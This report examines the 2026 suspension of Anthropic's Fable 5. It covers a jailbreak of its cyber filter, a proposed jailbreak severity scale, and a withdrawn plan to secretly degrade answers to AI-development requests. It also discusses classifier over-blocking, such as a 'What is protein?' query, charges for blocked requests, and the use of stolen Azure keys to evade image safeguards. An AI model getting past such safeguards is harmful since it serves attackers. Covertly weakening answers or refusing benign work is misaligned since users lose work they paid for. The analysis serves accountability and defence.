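In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It said every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful ones through monitoring, so it required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days. Anthropic did accept that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

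The government's case is harder to assess because, as Just Security points out, it has not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, so its view has to be inferred from what officials said. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that anyone who got past Fable's guardrails could reach the attack capabilities of Mythos. He said Anthropic was responsible for fixing the weakness because it had itself described Mythos as a "cyber weapon" (Coinlive summarises his post). In a Politico report cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

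Some of the government's motives may have had little to do with the filter. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports worries that China might have gained access to Mythos, which a better classifier on Fable would not have prevented. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic had not honoured a recent executive order on cybersecurity or taken the matter seriously. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration was acting on objective security concerns, according to CyberScoop. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

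Security researchers mostly sided with Anthropic. The company sent the research report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped set up the Pentagon's first program to reward people who report flaws. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the test material was open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. In her view, the model did ordinary defensive work, and people then turned its output into scripts through several manual steps. Dozens of other experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support shows how much defenders valued the model, but it is weak evidence about the bypass, since she says colleagues had not yet read the report.

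How much weight each reading deserves depends partly on what to call the code that demonstrated the flaw. Moussouris describes the scripts as tests of whether a patch works, which every careful programmer needs. But code that proves a flaw is still open can also be the start of an attack, and Anthropic's rules list writing exploits among the things Fable 5 should block. Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws, while its 30 June account included the exploit.

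Anthropic showed that weaker models could match what Fable 5 produced for Amazon's researchers. That is good evidence that the output in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, which someone might have tried on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. The government had learned of the bypass days after release, and it had some reason to want to know first whether the technique could expose that ability. But nothing officials have said in public explains why a measure narrower than cutting off every foreign user would have failed in the meantime.

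Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the fix, at least for the exact technique in the report. On the second prediction, Anthropic did give up some usefulness to block something it maintains was harmless. It concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how much more often.

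### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its program for giving defenders access to Mythos. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

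An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get the level:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
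| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Assessors can raise the result, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw that month, the rating would have been severe, because the example assumes no other tool could find it then and the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

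Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that another of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rates CJS-4, at the opposite end of the scale.

The scale therefore measures what an attacker gains, and a filter's failure counts only as far as it adds to that gain. A technique that defeated every safeguard on a weak model could still score zero, because the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The scale suits a provider making an outcome claim, but it can't be used to check a detection claim, since a filter could miss most of what it should block without producing a jailbreak above CJS-0. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report would put the capability gain at or near zero. Someone who thought the technique could reach harder flaws would score it higher, so the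 scale alone would not have settled the argument in June, though it would have shown both sides that they disagreed about the first axis.

Resilient Cyber raises two further difficulties, drawing on twenty years of scoring ordinary software flaws with a similar system called CVSS. The first is that a score without context is a poor guide to action. The US government's cybersecurity agency recently stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal bodies, because the scores do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot matters less than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems, but the scale's four axes do not distinguish them. The second difficulty is that the companies drafting the scale sell the models it will rate. Resilient Cyber would prefer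 to move the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security standards. The conflict of interest is real, though Resilient Cyber's author also has a stake in this proposal because he helped found OWASP's own scoring project.

### Releasing a model on the strength of its filter

Anthropic could not argue that Fable 5 lacked dangerous abilities, because it had spent two months telling people that Mythos had them. It had to argue that the safeguards kept those abilities out of reach. Anthropic lost permission to sell the model even though the safeguards met the standard it had set for itself. By 30 June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported by then to be minor.

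Anthropic had made something close to an outcome claim, that the safeguards reduced Fable's risks to about those of models already on sale. Officials treated the bypass as a failed detection claim, because the filter was supposed to stop this kind of request and did not. The outcome claim can be true even when the detection claim is false. But if a provider has not said in advance which failures it expects and what it will do about them, outsiders may reasonably conclude from the first failure that the whole argument is wrong. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely, but it had not agreed with the government on what would count as a serious one.

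Since then it has promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards before release, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test each fix. It has also set up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report jailbreaks. These measures add to its safety argument beyond the filter itself, which is only one of the things a regulator will look at.

The order also distinguished people by nationality, which Anthropic's systems could not do, and no classifier could have fixed that. A fixed filter lets a provider treat all customers alike without knowing who they are, but that is not enough when a government demands that the provider treat them differently.

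How far the Fable 5 case generalises is doubtful. It shows that a model with strong filters and no known universal jailbreak can still come off the market, but not how often such filters fail. It also doesn't show how many attacks the filter prevented in its first three days, because successful blocks leave no public trace. Nobody can say whether the outcome depended on personal hostility, fears about China or the contested bypass, because all three were present at once.

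### The filter that users could not see

A different safeguard had caused an uproar within hours of the launch. When a request looked like work on building advanced AI models, such as work on training infrastructure, Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answer without telling the user.

Page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and safety, disclosed that Fable 5 would notify users when it passed a cybersecurity or biology request to another model. It would answer requests about AI development as usual, but less well than it could. According to the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic would do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it wrote, or using a slightly retrained version.

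Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably send much more than average. At ten times the average, the share falls to about 3%, which is still enough to spoil a research project if its staff don't know their traffic is affected.

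The critics included people who usually support Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the plan "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while holding others back. Goldman (2026) reports these reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

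Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. From then on, Fable 5 would openly switch restricted requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The restriction itself remains in the API as the "frontier_llm" category.

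One argument for hiding a filter is that an attacker who sees a block knows to try again with different words, whereas one who gets a poor answer may not realise that anything interfered. Anthropic had noticed a version of this in its 2025 public demonstration, where instant feedback made the participants' task easier. The argument has some force for weapons instructions but is much weaker for AI development, where most of the people affected would have been doing lawful work and the provider would have been charging them for answers it had deliberately made worse.

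### What a visible block gives the customer

Businesses that build on an API have to answer for their own products, often with evidence from tests. For example, a company that sells an assistant for machine learning engineers might test it on a broad set of tasks and find that 92.5% of the answers are right. Without the company's knowledge, the provider weakens answers to a tenth of the tasks, so the model is right on 70% of those and 95% of the rest. The product would then be good for most clients and bad for any client whose work falls entirely in the restricted tenth, but the company would conclude that it is slightly unreliable everywhere.

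When blocks are visible, the company can separate the two groups, because responses from Claude show the category of the block and which model answered. It can then measure each model's accuracy, warn clients about the affected subjects, and choose a fallback it has tested. If a client complains about an answer, staff can check which model wrote it.

When the API sends later requests in a conversation straight to the fallback model, the responses carry no marker of a switch, because no model refused that time. A company that counted only the markers would therefore underestimate how many of its answers came from the weaker model. Anthropic tells developers to read the model's name and the list of attempts in each response. If a company's claims depend on a particular fallback model, it should also specify that model, since Anthropic can change the default.

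When blocks are visible, a customer can count the requests that the filter stopped and look for false positives among them. But harmful answers that the filter missed look like any other answer, so a school or a bank can't tell from a clean log how often the filter misses them.

### False positives in live traffic

IntelliNews reports Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions, one of the few figures for the model's live traffic. The figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and a session can contain many requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and blocks fell at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, or five times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its weapons classifiers alone. The average of 20 requests is a guess, and blocks probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real rate per request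 could be higher or lower.

Individual reports show what some of the mistakes looked like. Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch, and the system switched to a weaker model. Within days the same question got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". A Resilient Cyber article describes asking the model for recent research on jailbreaks after its return in July, and the system switched to Opus 4.8. These examples show that such errors happen but not how common they are, because people post about the surprising blocks and not about the thousands of requests that went through.

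In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic cited users' complaints about overly broad safeguards as a sign of how strong they were, but blocking too much does not show that a filter is hard to bypass. A filter can block a schoolchild's question about protein and still miss a carefully worded request, and Amazon's researchers got past this one in the same week that users were complaining about it. After the model's return, Moussouris complained that oversensitive guardrails stop defenders while the bugs remain in the software for attackers to find.

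The best evidence of the problem's size is the 85% drop in biology fallbacks after Anthropic's August update. If the new classifier still catches what it should, most of the earlier fallbacks in those tests were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer. So for two months, apart from the suspension, a biology block on Fable 5 was very weak evidence that the user had asked for anything dangerous.

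No comparable figure exists for the cyber filter. Anthropic made that filter stricter on 1 July and says it is still working to reduce its false positives.

### Charging for blocked requests

Customers can now be charged for a false positive, in addition to losing time and getting a worse answer. Under rules that Anthropic dates to September 2026, it charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything. The categories are "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction". Blocks for "cyber" and "general_harms" remain free at that stage. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the request and the text already sent, whatever the category.

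Anthropic says its purpose is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Its red teams made hundreds of thousands of attempts against the weapons classifiers, and a search on that scale would be more expensive for someone who had to pay for each failure. Anthropic chose the three categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them, but it gives no error rate for any of them.

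Because harmful requests are rare, even a few mistakes could make up most of the blocks that customers pay for. To judge whether the charge is fair, customers would need to know what share of blocks in each category are mistakes.

The answer also depends on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. It blocks some biology research on purpose, because the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. When it blocks a vaccine researcher's request, it presumably doesn't count that as a false positive, though the researcher surely would. Anthropic warns in its description of the "bio" category that beneficial research can trigger it. The researcher now pays for both the refusal and the fallback model's answer, but Anthropic refunds the cost of loading the conversation into the second model's memory.

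By Anthropic's own criterion, the absence of "cyber" from the list of charged categories suggests that the cyber filter still produces too many false positives to justify charging. The company says the list may change as it measures and refines its filters, so if "cyber" is added later, that would be a rough public sign that the filter had improved.

The charge for failed attempts does not deter someone who uses a stolen API key, because the bill goes to the key's owner.

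### Stolen keys at Azure OpenAI

Microsoft had faced that problem on its own service. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of collecting API keys belonging to paying Azure OpenAI customers, using them to reach the service, and selling access to others. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, also supplied software that helped buyers produce images the safeguards should have stopped, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

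The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft cancelled the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. In February 2025 it named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam as developers of the tools and said it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal authorities. A preliminary injunction does not establish that the defendants did what Microsoft alleged.

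If Microsoft's account is right, there were two failures. The safeguards let through images they should have blocked, which is an ordinary filter error. The keys were also stolen, which no filter setting could have prevented. A thief gets whatever filters the key's owner has, including relaxed ones.

Stolen keys also undermine account-level safeguards. Monitoring attributes the misuse to the victim, and a suspension cuts off a legitimate business while the thief moves on to another key. In the risk model of Clymer and colleagues, banning an attacker helps because opening a new account takes time. A group with many stolen keys can avoid most of that delay. One lawsuit is not enough evidence to tell how common such groups are, but a provider that relies on bans to slow attackers has to account for stolen keys when it estimates how long a ban will delay them.
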